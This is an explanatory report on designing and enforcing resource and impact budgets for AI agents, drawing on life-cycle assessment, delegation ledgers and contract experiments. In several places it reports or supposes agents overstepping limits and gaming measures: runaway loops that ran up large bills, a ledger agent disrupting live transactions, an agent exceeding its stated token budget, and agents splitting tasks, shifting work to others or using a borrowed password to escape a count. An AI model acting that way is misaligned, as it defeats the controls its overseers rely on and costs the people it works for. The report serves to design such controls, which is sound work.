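# Accounting boundaries for an AI agent's resource use and impact

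## What a budget for an AI agent is, and what life-cycle assessment does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, spending resources and sometimes delegating. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to delegation, in which the user hands over a whole task and the system inspects files, runs commands, calls outside programs and creates or changes documents on its own. Those outside programs are its tools. A sub-agent is another AI system that the agent starts, instructs or builds to do part of the work.

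Someone who delegates like this usually wants to limit it, and a budget is the obvious way to do so. A budget can cap what the agent consumes or how much it changes the world. Either cap is meaningful only once someone has decided which activities count, what to compare them with, and where to stop counting. People who assess the environmental burdens of products have made the same decisions for decades. Their method, life-cycle assessment (LCA), adds up a product's burdens from raw material to disposal. Its users have found fixes for many of the difficulties that an agent's budget raises, but some of those fixes don't work for agents.

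### Two kinds of budget

A resource budget limits how much an agent may consume of each kind of resource, such as tokens, money, time or energy. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and AI companies use it to measure and charge for the text that a model reads and writes. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, write such a budget as a list of separate limits. Their sample values include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 of external costs. If *c<sub>i</sub>(t)* is the amount of resource *i* that the agent has used by time *t*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the limit for that resource, the agent is within budget only while *c<sub>i</sub>(t) ≤ b<sub>i</sub>* holds for every *i*. Because the limits are separate, nobody has to decide how many tokens a minute is worth, but running out of any one resource ends the job, however much of the others remains.

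An impact budget is a limit on how much an agent may change the world beyond what its task requires. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files. Deleting files takes only a few tokens and a second or two, so any resource budget large enough for the agent to work would also allow the deletion. The harm is the loss of the files. OpenAI asks for extra care with such tool calls because it may be impossible to undo a deletion or recall an email.

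Conversely, an agent can spend a lot of money while changing little in the world except bank balances.

### Why people want them

Most of the demand for resource budgets comes from people who want to avoid large bills. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, caught his agent wasting $1,000 in tokens in one weekend. Ye and Tan retell a costlier case from late 2025, in which an engineering team set up a research system of four agents and two of them fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to $47,000. The team had set no stop condition or spending limit, and nobody was monitoring the cost.

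A third case comes from a 2026 report on AI risk by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and is covered by Pogorelec (2026) in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives the sequence of events. A financial-services company had an agent reconciling its accounting ledger, with permission to read and write in the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. Nobody had attacked it. The agent also disrupted live business transactions, so the company had an impact problem as well as a $50,000 bill.

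The last two bills are nearly the same size, but the agents ran them up at very different speeds. If the clarification loop spent evenly, it cost about $180 an hour, and a two-hour time limit would have ended it at around $360. The same limit would have come too late for the ledger agent, which spent its $50,000 within the first hour. A spending limit would have stopped both, provided something tracked the spending as it happened. This is a good practical reason to state a budget for each resource. Yet when Ye and Tan compared eight widely used toolkits for building agents, they found that all eight had caps on rounds and running time, but they found nothing they regard as a proper cost budget.

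More people now have reason to care about agent budgets. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by the company's own researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Those researchers are a poor guide to an ordinary firm's spending, but a spending limit set in spring from the previous winter's bills is still unlikely to fit by summer.

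The wish for an impact budget came instead from AI-safety researchers, who had hypothetical and very powerful systems in mind. They wanted what they called a low-impact agent, one that completes its task with a small footprint. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, opens with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The apprentice orders a broom to fill a cauldron, and soon a legion of self-multiplying brooms is filling it again and again. The entry suggests that the brooms may be trying to make as certain as possible that the cauldron is full, which the order "fill the cauldron" doesn't rule out. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron and otherwise disturb as little as it could.

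*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) uses a later example from the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else". The task is deliberately far beyond present technology, so that only a powerful system could do it. The instruction to do nothing else is the safety requirement, and research on low impact tries to make it precise.

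A list of harms for the agent to avoid would have to be complete, because an agent that gained a new ability could cause a harm that nobody had thought to list. A rule to disturb little would cover unlisted harms too. Arbital's entry expresses the hope that such a rule has a simple core, or at least a simpler one than "avoid bad effects".

The same entry also gives reasons to doubt it. Every worthwhile task has consequences that its owner wants or at least accepts. A cure for cancer reduces the income of hospitals and raises the world's population, and nobody would want the agent to prevent either. But an agent might also paint cars pink using tiny machines that go on copying themselves after the cars are done. Allowing the first set of consequences while forbidding the second seems to require the judgement of good and bad that the simple rule was supposed to avoid. Naiff and Goel also find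 the idea hard to define. Intuitively, an action has low impact if it makes little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. Calculating that requires a default world, a measure of difference and a way of predicting effects, and the proposed formulas disagree about the first two.

A modest version of the problem now arises in ordinary products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in the details of a vague instruction by themselves while carefully controlling their side effects in the real world. This is a request for low impact without a numerical limit, which an impact budget would add.

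### Life-cycle assessment, by way of a T-shirt

LCA similarly aims to quantify everything a product does to the environment. ISO (2006), the international standards body, set out the principles in standard 14040, which it reviewed and confirmed in 2022. A companion standard, 14044, contains the detailed requirements. The method has four phases, which can be illustrated with a cotton T-shirt.

A life-cycle assessment starts by defining its goal and scope. Suppose a clothing company wants to know which stage of a shirt's life does the most damage. The assessor writes down that question and then the functional unit, which is the amount of service the total will refer to, such as one shirt worn and washed until it falls apart. The assessor then sets the system boundary, which separates the activities the account counts from those it leaves out. The boundary might include the cotton farm, the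 spinning mill, the dye house, the ship, the customer's washing machine and the rubbish dump, but exclude the construction of the mill.

In the inventory phase, the assessor records what enters and leaves every process inside the boundary. The farm takes in water, fertiliser and diesel, while the dye house takes in heat and chemicals and releases dirty water. Pålsson and Riise, in *Phases in an LCA study*, describe the work as collecting data for each process and adding its contribution to the total for the system. At the end, the assessor has a long list of physical quantities in litres, kilograms and kilowatt-hours, with no obvious way to compare them.

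Impact assessment turns the list into totals for a few kinds of harm. Burning diesel releases carbon dioxide, and fertilised soil gives off nitrous oxide. Both gases warm the climate, so the assessor multiplies the amount of each by a standard factor for its warming strength and adds the results. Fertiliser that runs off into a river is counted separately, as water pollution. Bodies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency provide the factors, as Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, which argues that developers should apply LCA to AI models.

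In the last phase, interpretation, the assessor works out what conclusions the totals support. This means finding the stage that contributes most, checking the data for gaps, and testing whether the result changes under other assumptions, such as how hot and how often people wash their shirts. If washing dominates the total under every assumption tested, a cleaner dye would not reduce it much.

A resource budget for an agent corresponds roughly to the second phase, because it lists each quantity in its own unit. An impact budget also needs an equivalent of the third phase, but no ready-made factors exist for agents.

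The system boundary is hard to draw because a supply chain has no natural end. The spinning mill needs steel machines, and the steelworks needs electricity, ore and machines of its own, many of them also steel. The power station that supplies the steelworks contains steel too, so the chain loops back on itself as well as branching. An assessor can never finish following every link, so they have to choose where to stop. The assessment omits everything beyond that point, and the omitted part is called the truncation error.

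That decision can affect the result more than anything else in the study. Fernandez and colleagues cite estimates of large language models' water use that differ by orders of magnitude, partly because only some researchers counted water used away from the data centre. Tracing an agent's effects forward also has no natural stopping point. Arbital's entry notes that even twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually pull, infinitesimally, on atoms on the far side of the galaxy.

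### Four tests for a budget

A well-defined budget passes four tests, which the rest of this report uses to help judge which of LCA's fixes an agent's budget can borrow. The tests don't come from any standard or published paper. They are meant only to distinguish budgets that limit something definite from budgets that merely look exact.

- It is repeatable: two accountants who work separately from the same records arrive at the same total. If they arrive at different totals, whether the agent has overspent depends on who did the counting.
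- It is closed: moving work elsewhere does not lower the count. An agent that passes a job to a sub-agent or buys it from an outside service must still find that job in its own total, or the budget rewards it for moving the work out of sight.
- It is convergent: once the accountant has counted out to the boundary, counting further changes the total very little. Without this property the total mostly reflects the point at which somebody chose to stop.
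- It is timely: the accountant has the number before the agent acts. A total that arrives with the invoice can settle who pays, but it cannot hold anything back.

Of the four tests, closure and timeliness matter more for agents than for T-shirts, because an agent chooses its next step while the count is running. Arbital's entry warns that a capable agent has a reason to look for whatever the measure misses. A T-shirt can't respond to its assessment, though the company that makes it may. The tests also conflict with each other. A wider boundary makes a budget harder to evade, but the count takes longer and includes estimates on which careful accountants can disagree.

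### An agent with a budget

An invented example will illustrate these questions from here on. A retailer's supplier records contain outdated product codes and prices that do not match the invoices. The retailer assigns an agent to reconcile the records and send corrected orders to the suppliers. The agent has two sub-agents. One compares invoices with past orders, and the other looks up suppliers' current details through a search service that charges for each query. The agent sends the orders itself, using a mail tool.

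The retailer sets a budget of 2 million tokens, $40 of purchases and two hours. The $40 covers what the agents buy while working, mainly searches, but not the goods the retailer orders from its suppliers. The ledger agent paid a little over $3 a call. At that price, $40 would run out after a dozen calls, so metering purchases as they happened would quickly end a similar loop.

The retailer also has not decided whether the 2 million tokens cover the sub-agents' reading and writing as well as the agent's own, or whether the two hours are elapsed time or the working time of all three added together. It has not set an impact budget either. If the agent misreads a record and orders 400 crates where the shop needs 40, the message uses a few hundred tokens, a few seconds and none of the $40, but the supplier starts packing 400 crates.

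## Saying what the budget is for and what unit it applies to

The retailer has to decide what the budget is for before it can settle whether the sub-agents' tokens count or how many crates are too many. Life-cycle assessors also have to start with the goal and scope. ISO 14044, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Environmental Management — Life Cycle Assessment — Requirements and Guidelines* (2009), requires them to state how people will use the result, why they want it, who will receive it, and whether anyone will use it to claim publicly that one product is better than another. They then define the functional unit and the system boundary, which must both be consistent with the goal.

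The same order makes sense for budgets. Someone billing a customer for an agent's work needs a different total from someone trying to stop the agent from wrecking a database, even if both start from the same log.

### Shares and consequences

An attributional account assigns a share of existing burdens to a product or agent, while a consequential account estimates how a decision changes total burdens. *Digesting the alphabet soup of LCA* (Guinée, Cucurachi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with electricity. An attributional study might calculate the life-cycle impact of one kilowatt-hour from the French grid in 2006, while a consequential study would estimate what happens when somebody decides to buy one more. *Market information in life cycle assessment*, a Danish government publication, describes the attributional question as "who shall we blame" and the consequential one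 as "what will happen if we do or don't do this".

The two accounts can give opposite advice. In *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, Brander, Burrit and Christ (2019) imagine a market with four interchangeable products that come into production in a fixed order as demand rises.

| Product | Units made | Emissions per unit (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50 |
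| B | 10 | 7.5 | 75 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 45 | 7 on average | 315 |

Now suppose a buyer needs one more unit, and a workshop outside this market could make it for 8 kg. Based on the attributional figures, the buyer should choose product A, at 5 kg. But A's makers are already working at full capacity. If the buyer takes one of their units, another customer has to buy elsewhere, and the makers of D, the only ones with room to expand, produce one more. Choosing A therefore adds 10 kg to the world's emissions and choosing the workshop adds 8 kg, so the buyer should choose the workshop. Using the market average would also have led to the wrong choice, because at 7 kg it is lower than the workshop's figure.

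Attributional figures do have the advantage of adding up to the actual total. The four products' totals come to the 315 kg that the makers emitted. Multiplying the consequential figure of 10 kg by all 45 units gives 450 kg, which is more than the makers emitted, so an accountant can't use consequential figures to divide a known total.

### The dispute over policy

Most life-cycle assessments are attributional, and governments often receive their results when choosing between policies. Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013), in *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits*, argued that this misleads policymakers. Biofuels are the best-known case. If a study finds that a new fuel has half the emissions of petrol, a law promoting the fuel won't necessarily save the other half, because the study didn't estimate what the law would change.

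The paper drew several replies. Dale and Kim (2014), in *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested*, questioned whether anyone could check consequential forecasts against the real world. Suh and Yang doubted that economic models could predict how whole systems respond. Brandão, Clift and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Life Cycle Assessment*, defended attributional results for other purposes. Brander and colleagues summarise those purposes as product labels and compliance with regulations.

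Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2014), in *Response to "On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA"*, complained that Suh and Yang had attacked a straw man. Their original paper had warned that consequential studies depend on scenarios, and that different framings of a problem can produce conflicting but equally plausible results. They thought this uncertainty was useful to a decision-maker, who should prefer an option that does well in every plausible scenario. They also accepted attributional accounts for allocating responsibility for harm.

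So the two sides were closer than the titles suggest. They still disagreed about whether an uncertain estimate of the right quantity is better than a more certain estimate of the wrong one. For someone making a decision it usually is, since the buyer above who trusted the more certain figure of 5 kg would have made the worse choice. Guinée and colleagues call the battle between schools a dead end because LCA results are largely unverifiable and no evidence can show one type of model to be superior. That is a fair warning about forecasts, but a share and a change are still different quantities, even when both are measured badly.

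*Relevance of attributional and consequential information for environmental product labelling* (Weidema, Simas and colleagues, 2020) reports that every environmental labelling scheme in use is attributional, despite general agreement in the literature that labels should be consequential. One likely reason is that two auditors can agree on an attributional share by reading the same invoices, but have more room to disagree about a consequential forecast.

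### Which account an agent's budget needs

A cap on spending needs an attributional account. The retailer wants the figures for all its agents to add up to its bill, and it can read each agent's share from a meter while the agent works. Charging a customer or a department needs the same kind of account.

Even when the budget is in money, the right figure can depend on the budget's purpose. Suppose the search service sold a flat plan of 30,000 queries a month for $300, and the retailer's systems used all of them. An agent that made 500 of the queries would account for $5 of the bill, which is a reasonable amount to charge the purchasing department. But stopping the agent would save nothing, because the retailer would still owe $300. A manager deciding whether to stop it needs the consequential figure, which is $0.

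Preventing damage always needs the consequential figure, which measures the difference the agent's action makes. Suppose the agent enters a wrong pack size in the supplier records, and that night the retailer's ordinary stock program reads the record and orders 400 crates instead of 40. An account that assigns each order to the system that sent it would count all 400 crates against the stock program and none against the agent. To stop the mistake, a limit has to count the 360 extra crates against the agent's edit before the agent makes it. Assigning orders by sender can also overstate the agent's effect. If the agent sends an order for 40 crates that the stock program would have sent an hour later, all 40 are attributed to the agent even though it made almost no difference.

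This kind of count is harder to make repeatable and timely because it needs a forecast and a baseline (the world or action the accountant compares against to measure the change). But Dale and Kim's worry about testing is less serious here than it is for a national economy. The retailer can make the edit on a copy of its records and watch what the stock program does, which nobody can do with the Danish wheat market. This test covers only the retailer's own systems, so the supplier's reaction remains a guess.

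Brander and colleagues raise another difficulty with relying on consequences alone. A decision-maker is responsible for the consequences of things it could have done and didn't, and there may be too many of these for anyone to work through. An impact budget mostly avoids this problem because it covers only what the agent proposes to do. But it leaves out harm the agent causes by not acting, unless inaction counts as an action.

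They recommend using both accounts in turn. Their example is a food company whose suppliers catch wild fish by dragging nets along the seabed. An attributional account makes the company responsible for that damage and lets it set a target, such as halving it in two years. The company could meet the target at once by switching to farmed fish. But when it does a consequential check, it finds that other firms would probably buy the wild fish instead, so the seabed would be no better off. It therefore persuades the trawler operator to change its nets. *Social responsibility is always consequential*, a rebuttal by Weidema and colleagues, defends their view that the consequential account is compulsory and responsibility for the rest of the supply chain is optional.

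For agents, the two-step version is more useful. An agent close to its $40 limit might stop paying for searches and email 300 suppliers to ask for their details. Its recorded spending would be lower, but the suppliers' staff would now be doing the work. The retailer still needs the $40 limit to control its bill, but it also needs to check what the agent does to stay under that limit.

### Choosing the unit

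ISO explains the functional unit by comparing paper towels with a hot-air dryer. The unit is a pair of dried hands, and the assessor works out how much paper or hot air it takes to dry each pair. If the assessor chose one paper towel as the unit instead, a thinner towel would look like an improvement even if people started using three to dry their hands.

AI assessors are still working out what unit to use for the service an AI system provides. ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), which the European telecoms standards body developed jointly with its United Nations counterpart, call for a unit that specifies function, quantity, duration and quality. But their example for text generation is only a number of tokens, counting the user's prompt, the answer, and the "thinking" tokens the model produces before the answer. ETSI acknowledges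 that its examples omit quality and tells practitioners to add it.

The choice of unit can also move the system boundary. ETSI describes a refrigerator with a basic mode and an AI mode that adjusts the cooling to suit the contents. The assessor has to include the AI if the unit is ten years of cold storage in AI mode, but leaves it out if the unit is ten years in basic mode. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works on AI's environmental footprint, finds that they differ so much in scope, metrics and methods that they are difficult to compare, so they offer no settled practice to copy.

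Tokens are the easiest unit to meter and among the worst to set a limit by. Suppose one agent finishes the reconciliation with 2 million tokens at $5 per million, and another finishes it with 500,000 tokens at $12 per million. The second costs $6 against the first one's $10, but it would fail a limit of $10 per million tokens that the first would pass. An impact limit per token would be worse still, because an agent could earn permission to do more damage by writing more. (A cap on the total number of tokens is a different thing, and a sensible one. There the token is what the retailer limits, and the unit is whatever work the cap covers.)

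Limiting each action is less safe than it seems, because although actions are what change the world, they have no fixed size. One command can delete a single file or a folder of ten thousand, so a limit on the number of actions encourages an agent to do more with each one. A limit on the size of each action encourages it to split the work into more actions. If the retailer forbids any order above 50 crates, an agent that has misread the record can still send ten orders of 40. It may do this without trying to evade the rule, simply because the mail tool rejects the large order and accepts smaller ones.

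If each piece of work has its own limit of *b*, then *n* pieces may use up to *n* × *b*, and the limit means little unless somebody also limits *n*. Charging all the pieces to one account fixes this for tokens and dollars because they add up. Ten $4 purchases use as much of the budget as one $40 purchase. This can fail for impact if the impact formula doesn't add up in the same way. A formula that squared the number of unwanted crates, to penalise large mistakes heavily, would score one order of 400 at 160,000 but ten orders of 40 at only 16,000 in total. The accountant would have to add the crates together before squaring them.

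A completed task is the best basic unit for most agent budgets, and is the closest equivalent to a pair of dried hands. The unit has to include a standard of quality, or the agent can stay within budget by doing the job badly. Resources used in failed attempts also have to count. If an agent gives up on two runs after 1.5 million tokens each and succeeds on a third run of the same length, every run stays within the retailer's 2 million, but the completed task has used 4.5 million.

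Tasks are also easy to split. The retailer considers the reconciliation one task, but an agent could treat each of 300 suppliers as a separate task and claim 2 million tokens for each, or 600 million altogether. Starting sub-agents has a similar effect if each assignment counts as a new task with its own allowance. The person who sets the budget therefore has to decide what counts as one task, and the agent must not be able to change that definition.

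Even an honest budget per task does not limit the number of tasks. LCA has the same limitation. ISO warns that LCA results are relative to the functional unit and don't predict whether anyone will exceed a threshold. A factory can halve the emissions of each shirt and still pollute more by making three times as many. Brander and colleagues describe one solution, which companies use when they set climate targets. It derives a limit per unit from estimates of an industry's future production and its share of the global carbon budget. The retailer could likewise divide a monthly allowance by the number of reconciliations it expects. But it could exceed the allowance if it runs more reconciliations than expected, so a ceiling on the monthly total is safer.

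Days and months make good ceilings for that reason, but they are poor units by themselves. A daily limit doesn't measure whether the agent has achieved anything, and it can halt useful work on a busy day. An agent could also use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. A daily limit large enough for a normal day's work also won't stop a fast mistake early, because an agent that spends as fast as the ledger agent did can waste the whole allowance before noon.

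The longest unit is the whole deployment, the entire period a company keeps an agent in service. A limit on this scale covers every task, so splitting a task into pieces doesn't increase the allowance. But an agent could use up a year's allowance in its first week, and if the limit applies to each copy of the agent separately, starting a second copy doubles the total. The limit should apply to the company or department that runs the agent, however many copies there are.

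### What to write down

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO 14044 allows assessors to revise the goal and scope during a study if they record and justify the change. A budget needs a stricter rule. The retailer can revise its unit between reconciliations, once it has seen the costs, but a budget whose unit changes during a run no longer limits that run. A notice in the standard also says that ISO did not intend it for contractual purposes, and a budget that can stop work or determine who pays is quite like a contract.

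Before the agent starts, the retailer has to record the following choices twice, once for its spending limit and once for its limit on wrong orders, because the two limits need different accounts and different units. The answers shown here are invented but workable.

| Choice | Resource budget | Impact budget |
|---|---|---|
| What decision will the total inform? | When to stop the agent, and which department pays | Whether the agent may send an order or edit a record |
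| Which account? | Attributional | Consequential |
| What is the unit? | One weekly reconciliation of all 300 suppliers | One supplier's deliveries over one week |
| What quality must the work reach? | No more than 1 wrong product code in 100 on a spot check | The same |
| What is the limit per unit? | 2 million tokens, $40 and two hours, including failed runs | 20 crates beyond what the task requires, added up across all orders |
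| What is the ceiling over all units? | 10 million tokens and $200 a month | 500 crates a week across all suppliers |
| Who decides that a new unit has begun? | The purchasing manager | The calendar |

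## Metering what the agent and its delegates use

The retailer's resource budget is easier to make exact than its limit on wrong orders, because software can count what the agent consumes as it works. The retailer can send every model call, search and email through a gateway, a program that checks the remaining budget before passing on each request and then records what the request used. Comparing the use of each resource with its limit is enough for an agent that works alone, but the retailer also needs a rule for delegation because its agent has two sub-agents.

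### Passing a budget down

To keep new sub-agents from adding to the total allowance, their budgets have to come out of the agent's. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, state the rule for a team of agents that writes software. Let *B<sub>A</sub>* be the budget of agent *A*, *c<sub>A</sub>* the amount that *A* uses itself, and *B<sub>1</sub>* to *B<sub>k</sub>* the budgets it hands to its *k* sub-agents. Then, for each resource separately,

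*c<sub>A</sub>* + *B<sub>1</sub>* + … + *B<sub>k</sub>* ≤ *B<sub>A</sub>*.

Under this rule, the sub-agents' tokens count towards the retailer's 2 million. Whether they did was one of the questions the retailer had left open. The table shows the tokens used in part of a run.

| Event | Change | Left to use or hand down |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts work | | 2,000,000 |
| It reads the supplier records | −300,000 | 1,700,000 |
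| It starts the sub-agent that compares invoices | −900,000 | 800,000 |
| It starts the sub-agent that looks up suppliers | −600,000 | 200,000 |
| It requests 400,000 for a third sub-agent, to check the draft orders, and the gateway refuses | 0 | 200,000 |
| The invoice sub-agent finishes after using 650,000 | +250,000 | 450,000 |
| The agent requests 250,000 for the third sub-agent, and the gateway agrees | −250,000 | 200,000 |

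The gateway refuses the 400,000-token request even if the agents have used far less than 2 million tokens by then, because the agent can't reallocate tokens it has already given to sub-agents, whether or not they have used them. The same rule applies to money. If the sub-agent that looks up suppliers holds $35 of the $40, the gateway would refuse to allocate $10 for searches to a third sub-agent, however many tokens were left.

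Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15% of the budget at the start for coordination and surprises, and returning unused budgets to a shared pool, as the table does. The agent can divide the rest equally, by the estimated difficulty of each job, or by asking the sub-agents what they need and capping their requests. The total stays within budget under any of these methods, but a poor division wastes some of it because one sub-agent runs out while another holds tokens it doesn't need.

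A budget divided among sub-agents can easily leave out the parent's own use. In Talluri and colleagues' sample budgets, an agent with 30 rounds of work, 100 calls and 500,000 tokens gives its three sub-agents a total of 30 rounds, 100 calls and 160,000 tokens. The parent keeps 340,000 tokens but has no rounds or calls in which to use them, so under the paper's rule it couldn't read the sub-agents' results.

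Time needs different treatment because agents can work in parallel. Three agents that work side by side for 40 minutes use 120 minutes of working time but only 40 minutes of clock time. An agent can divide working time among its sub-agents as it divides tokens, but with clock time it can give each sub-agent the same deadline it has. Talluri and colleagues add up the seconds even for agents working in parallel. This is safe, but under a two-hour limit it would reject a plan in which two sub-agents work side by side for 70 minutes each, even though the plan would finish in 70 minutes. The retailer mainly cares when the orders go out, so it should treat its two-hour limit as clock time.

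### Why the total holds

Under the delegation rule, total use stays within the budget however many layers of sub-agents there are. Let *T<sub>A</sub>* be the total that *A* and all the agents below it use. We prove that *T<sub>A</sub>* ≤ *B<sub>A</sub>* by induction, starting with the agents at the bottom.

An agent with no sub-agents uses only *c<sub>A</sub>*, and the gateway stops it at *B<sub>A</sub>*, so the claim is true for that agent. Now take an agent whose sub-agents all satisfy the claim, which means that *T<sub>1</sub>* ≤ *B<sub>1</sub>* and so on up to *T<sub>k</sub>* ≤ *B<sub>k</sub>*. Then

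*T<sub>A</sub>* = *c<sub>A</sub>* + *T<sub>1</sub>* + … + *T<sub>k</sub>* ≤ *c<sub>A</sub>* + *B<sub>1</sub>* + … + *B<sub>k</sub>* ≤ *B<sub>A</sub>*,

where the last step is the delegation rule. Repeating this argument layer by layer eventually reaches the agent at the top. If the invoice sub-agent split its 900,000 tokens among ten helpers, the retailer's 2 million would be safe even if the main agent didn't know the helpers existed. Starting more sub-agents no longer creates more allowance, so within the gateway the budget passes the closure test.

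The proof relies on some assumptions that can fail in practice:

- All use passes through the gateway. An agent that can run code might find another department's password for a model service and call the service directly. The ledger would then balance perfectly and still be wrong.
- The gateway knows what each call will cost. Talluri and colleagues assume a fixed cost for every use of a tool. If the cost varies and only its average is known, the basic guarantee covers only the average total.
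- Retries draw on the same pool. The ledger agent's 15,000 calls would all have passed a limit that started afresh with each attempt.
- Every run ends. A cap on rounds or a deadline takes care of this.

The number of tokens a model call will use isn't known in advance, because an answer has no fixed length. Ye and Tan point out that the token count is available only after the call finishes, so a monitor can block the next call but not the one that exceeds the limit. When several agents work at once, each could exceed the limit by one call.

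A gateway can prevent this by capping the length of the answer and reserving that many tokens for it. Suppose the agent has 50,000 tokens left and wants a model to read 30,000 tokens of records. The gateway can allow the call with an answer of at most 20,000 tokens, provided the cap also covers the model's "thinking". This makes the limit exact and timely, but it will sometimes cut an answer short or refuse a call that would have stayed within the limit.

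Talluri and colleagues check the entire delegation plan before the first model call. Each check takes 0.65 microseconds, far less than a model call. Ye and Tan check budgets during the run. The retailer needs checks during the run as well, because its agent asked for the third sub-agent only after the run had started.

### Lost replies and late charges

Workers can overspend when a message is lost, even if the ledger follows the delegation rule. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may make two payments. It allots one to worker A and one to worker B, and B pays. A sends its payment request, but the reply is lost. After waiting a while, the controlling program treats A as crashed and returns A's allotment to the pool. B uses it to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through.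 The workers have made three payments with permission for two, though each allocation looked correct when the program made it.

The retailer could have the same problem with a $3 search. If the connection drops after the sub-agent sends the query, the search service may or may not charge for it. A simple ledger that refunds the $3 will understate spending if the service does charge.

Zhu and Wang repair this by treating the budget as credits held in escrow, each with exactly one owner. Handing credit to a sub-agent takes it away from the parent in the same step. Before a paid call, the system reserves the most that the call could cost, and once the request has gone out it quarantines that amount. A valid receipt turns the quarantined credit into spending. Reliable proof that the call had no effect makes the credit available again. If neither ever arrives, the system can write the credit off,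 but it never releases credit merely because enough time has passed. At every moment,

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued.

The retailer's $40 might consist of $22 spent, $3 quarantined and $15 available. If the search service sends its charge an hour late, the ledger already has the $3 set aside to cover it. Each request carries a fixed key, so a repeated message or receipt doesn't count twice.

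Credits with a single owner also prevent double counting when two branches of work meet. Suppose both sub-agents refer the third one to the same allowance of 250,000 tokens for checking their results. A program that added up the references would give it 500,000 tokens. In Zhu and Wang's system, both references lead to the same credits, so the total is still 250,000.

This safety measure keeps everyone from using the money while a charge is uncertain, so a run with many lost replies could stall with most of its budget in quarantine. Zhu and Wang also show that if an unassigned dollar is available on both sides of a broken connection, both sides might spend it. This limits the shared pool that Ye and Tan recommend, because agents can safely draw on the pool only while they can reach it. For a two-hour job, the retailer could reasonably stop the agents whenever the ledger is unreachable, but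 a system that must continue through network failures has to divide its budget in advance.

Zhu and Wang tested the design with software that searches through possible sequences of events, and by crashing a small two-process version at awkward moments. Their checks caught a deliberately broken version that refunded credit after a timeout. They did not test the design with commercial models or in a working business. The underlying problem does occur in real businesses, though. *Token Budgets*, which they cite, documents 63 budget overruns in production systems and proposes a budget object that a program can transfer but not copy. That prevents double spending inside one running program, but the lost payment above involves several programs.

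### Four experiments with agent contracts

Ye and Tan tested budgets on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two of Google's smaller models from 2025. In three of their four experiments, they compared agents with and without a contract, their term for the full set of limits, permitted tools and success criteria.

The largest experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote a solution, and another ran it against test cases and either approved it or sent it back. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular updates on what was left. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. Average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The pairs with contracts solved 37 problems and those without solved 42, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). Including failed attempts, the pairs used about 6,500 tokens per solved problem with a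 contract and 58,000 without.

The token limit can't have caused that saving, because it never stopped a run. The standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200, and with so little spread around such a low average, none of the 70 contract runs can have used much more than 30,000 tokens, well below the 50,000 limit. The saving must have come from the cap on rounds, the reminders, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

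In the second experiment, Ye and Tan had three agents research a topic, analyse the findings and write a report, with 100,000 tokens to share and at most six web searches for the researcher. They found no violations of the conservation rule across 50 topics. But that result concerns only the budgets handed out. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The variance of the quality scores, which AI judges gave, was 26.7 times lower with contracts. Most of that gap came from a single run without a contract that failed completely, and the ratio falls to 1.4 when that run is left out.

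The third experiment gave the same 50 logic puzzles to a model under three contracts.

| Contract | Reasoning allowed | Time limit | Correct | Timed out | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% | 0 |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% | 718 |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% | 1,519 |

The balanced contract used 75% more tokens in total than the urgent one and raised the success rate by 16 percentage points (*p* ≈ 0.05). Most of the urgent contract's failures were timeouts, and some of those puzzles might have needed only another minute, so the extra reasoning may not explain the improvement. Whatever the cause, a tight budget can lose more in failed work than it saves.

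In the last experiment, single agents wrote messages for 24 urgent crises. Agents with a contract that set a quality target and capped the number of rounds used 23% fewer tokens than agents without one (*p* = 0.005), with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted anything.

Together, the experiments provide good evidence that caps on rounds and clear stopping points prevent waste. They provide much less evidence about halting an agent at a token limit, since the only reported case is the agent that reached 56,000 tokens.

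### Telling a model its budget

That agent had its budget in its instructions and still went 40% over. Ye and Tan distinguish limits like this, which are only stated to the model, from limits that a program outside the model enforces. A model can exceed a stated limit, but the outside program halts the run between actions, without needing the model's cooperation.

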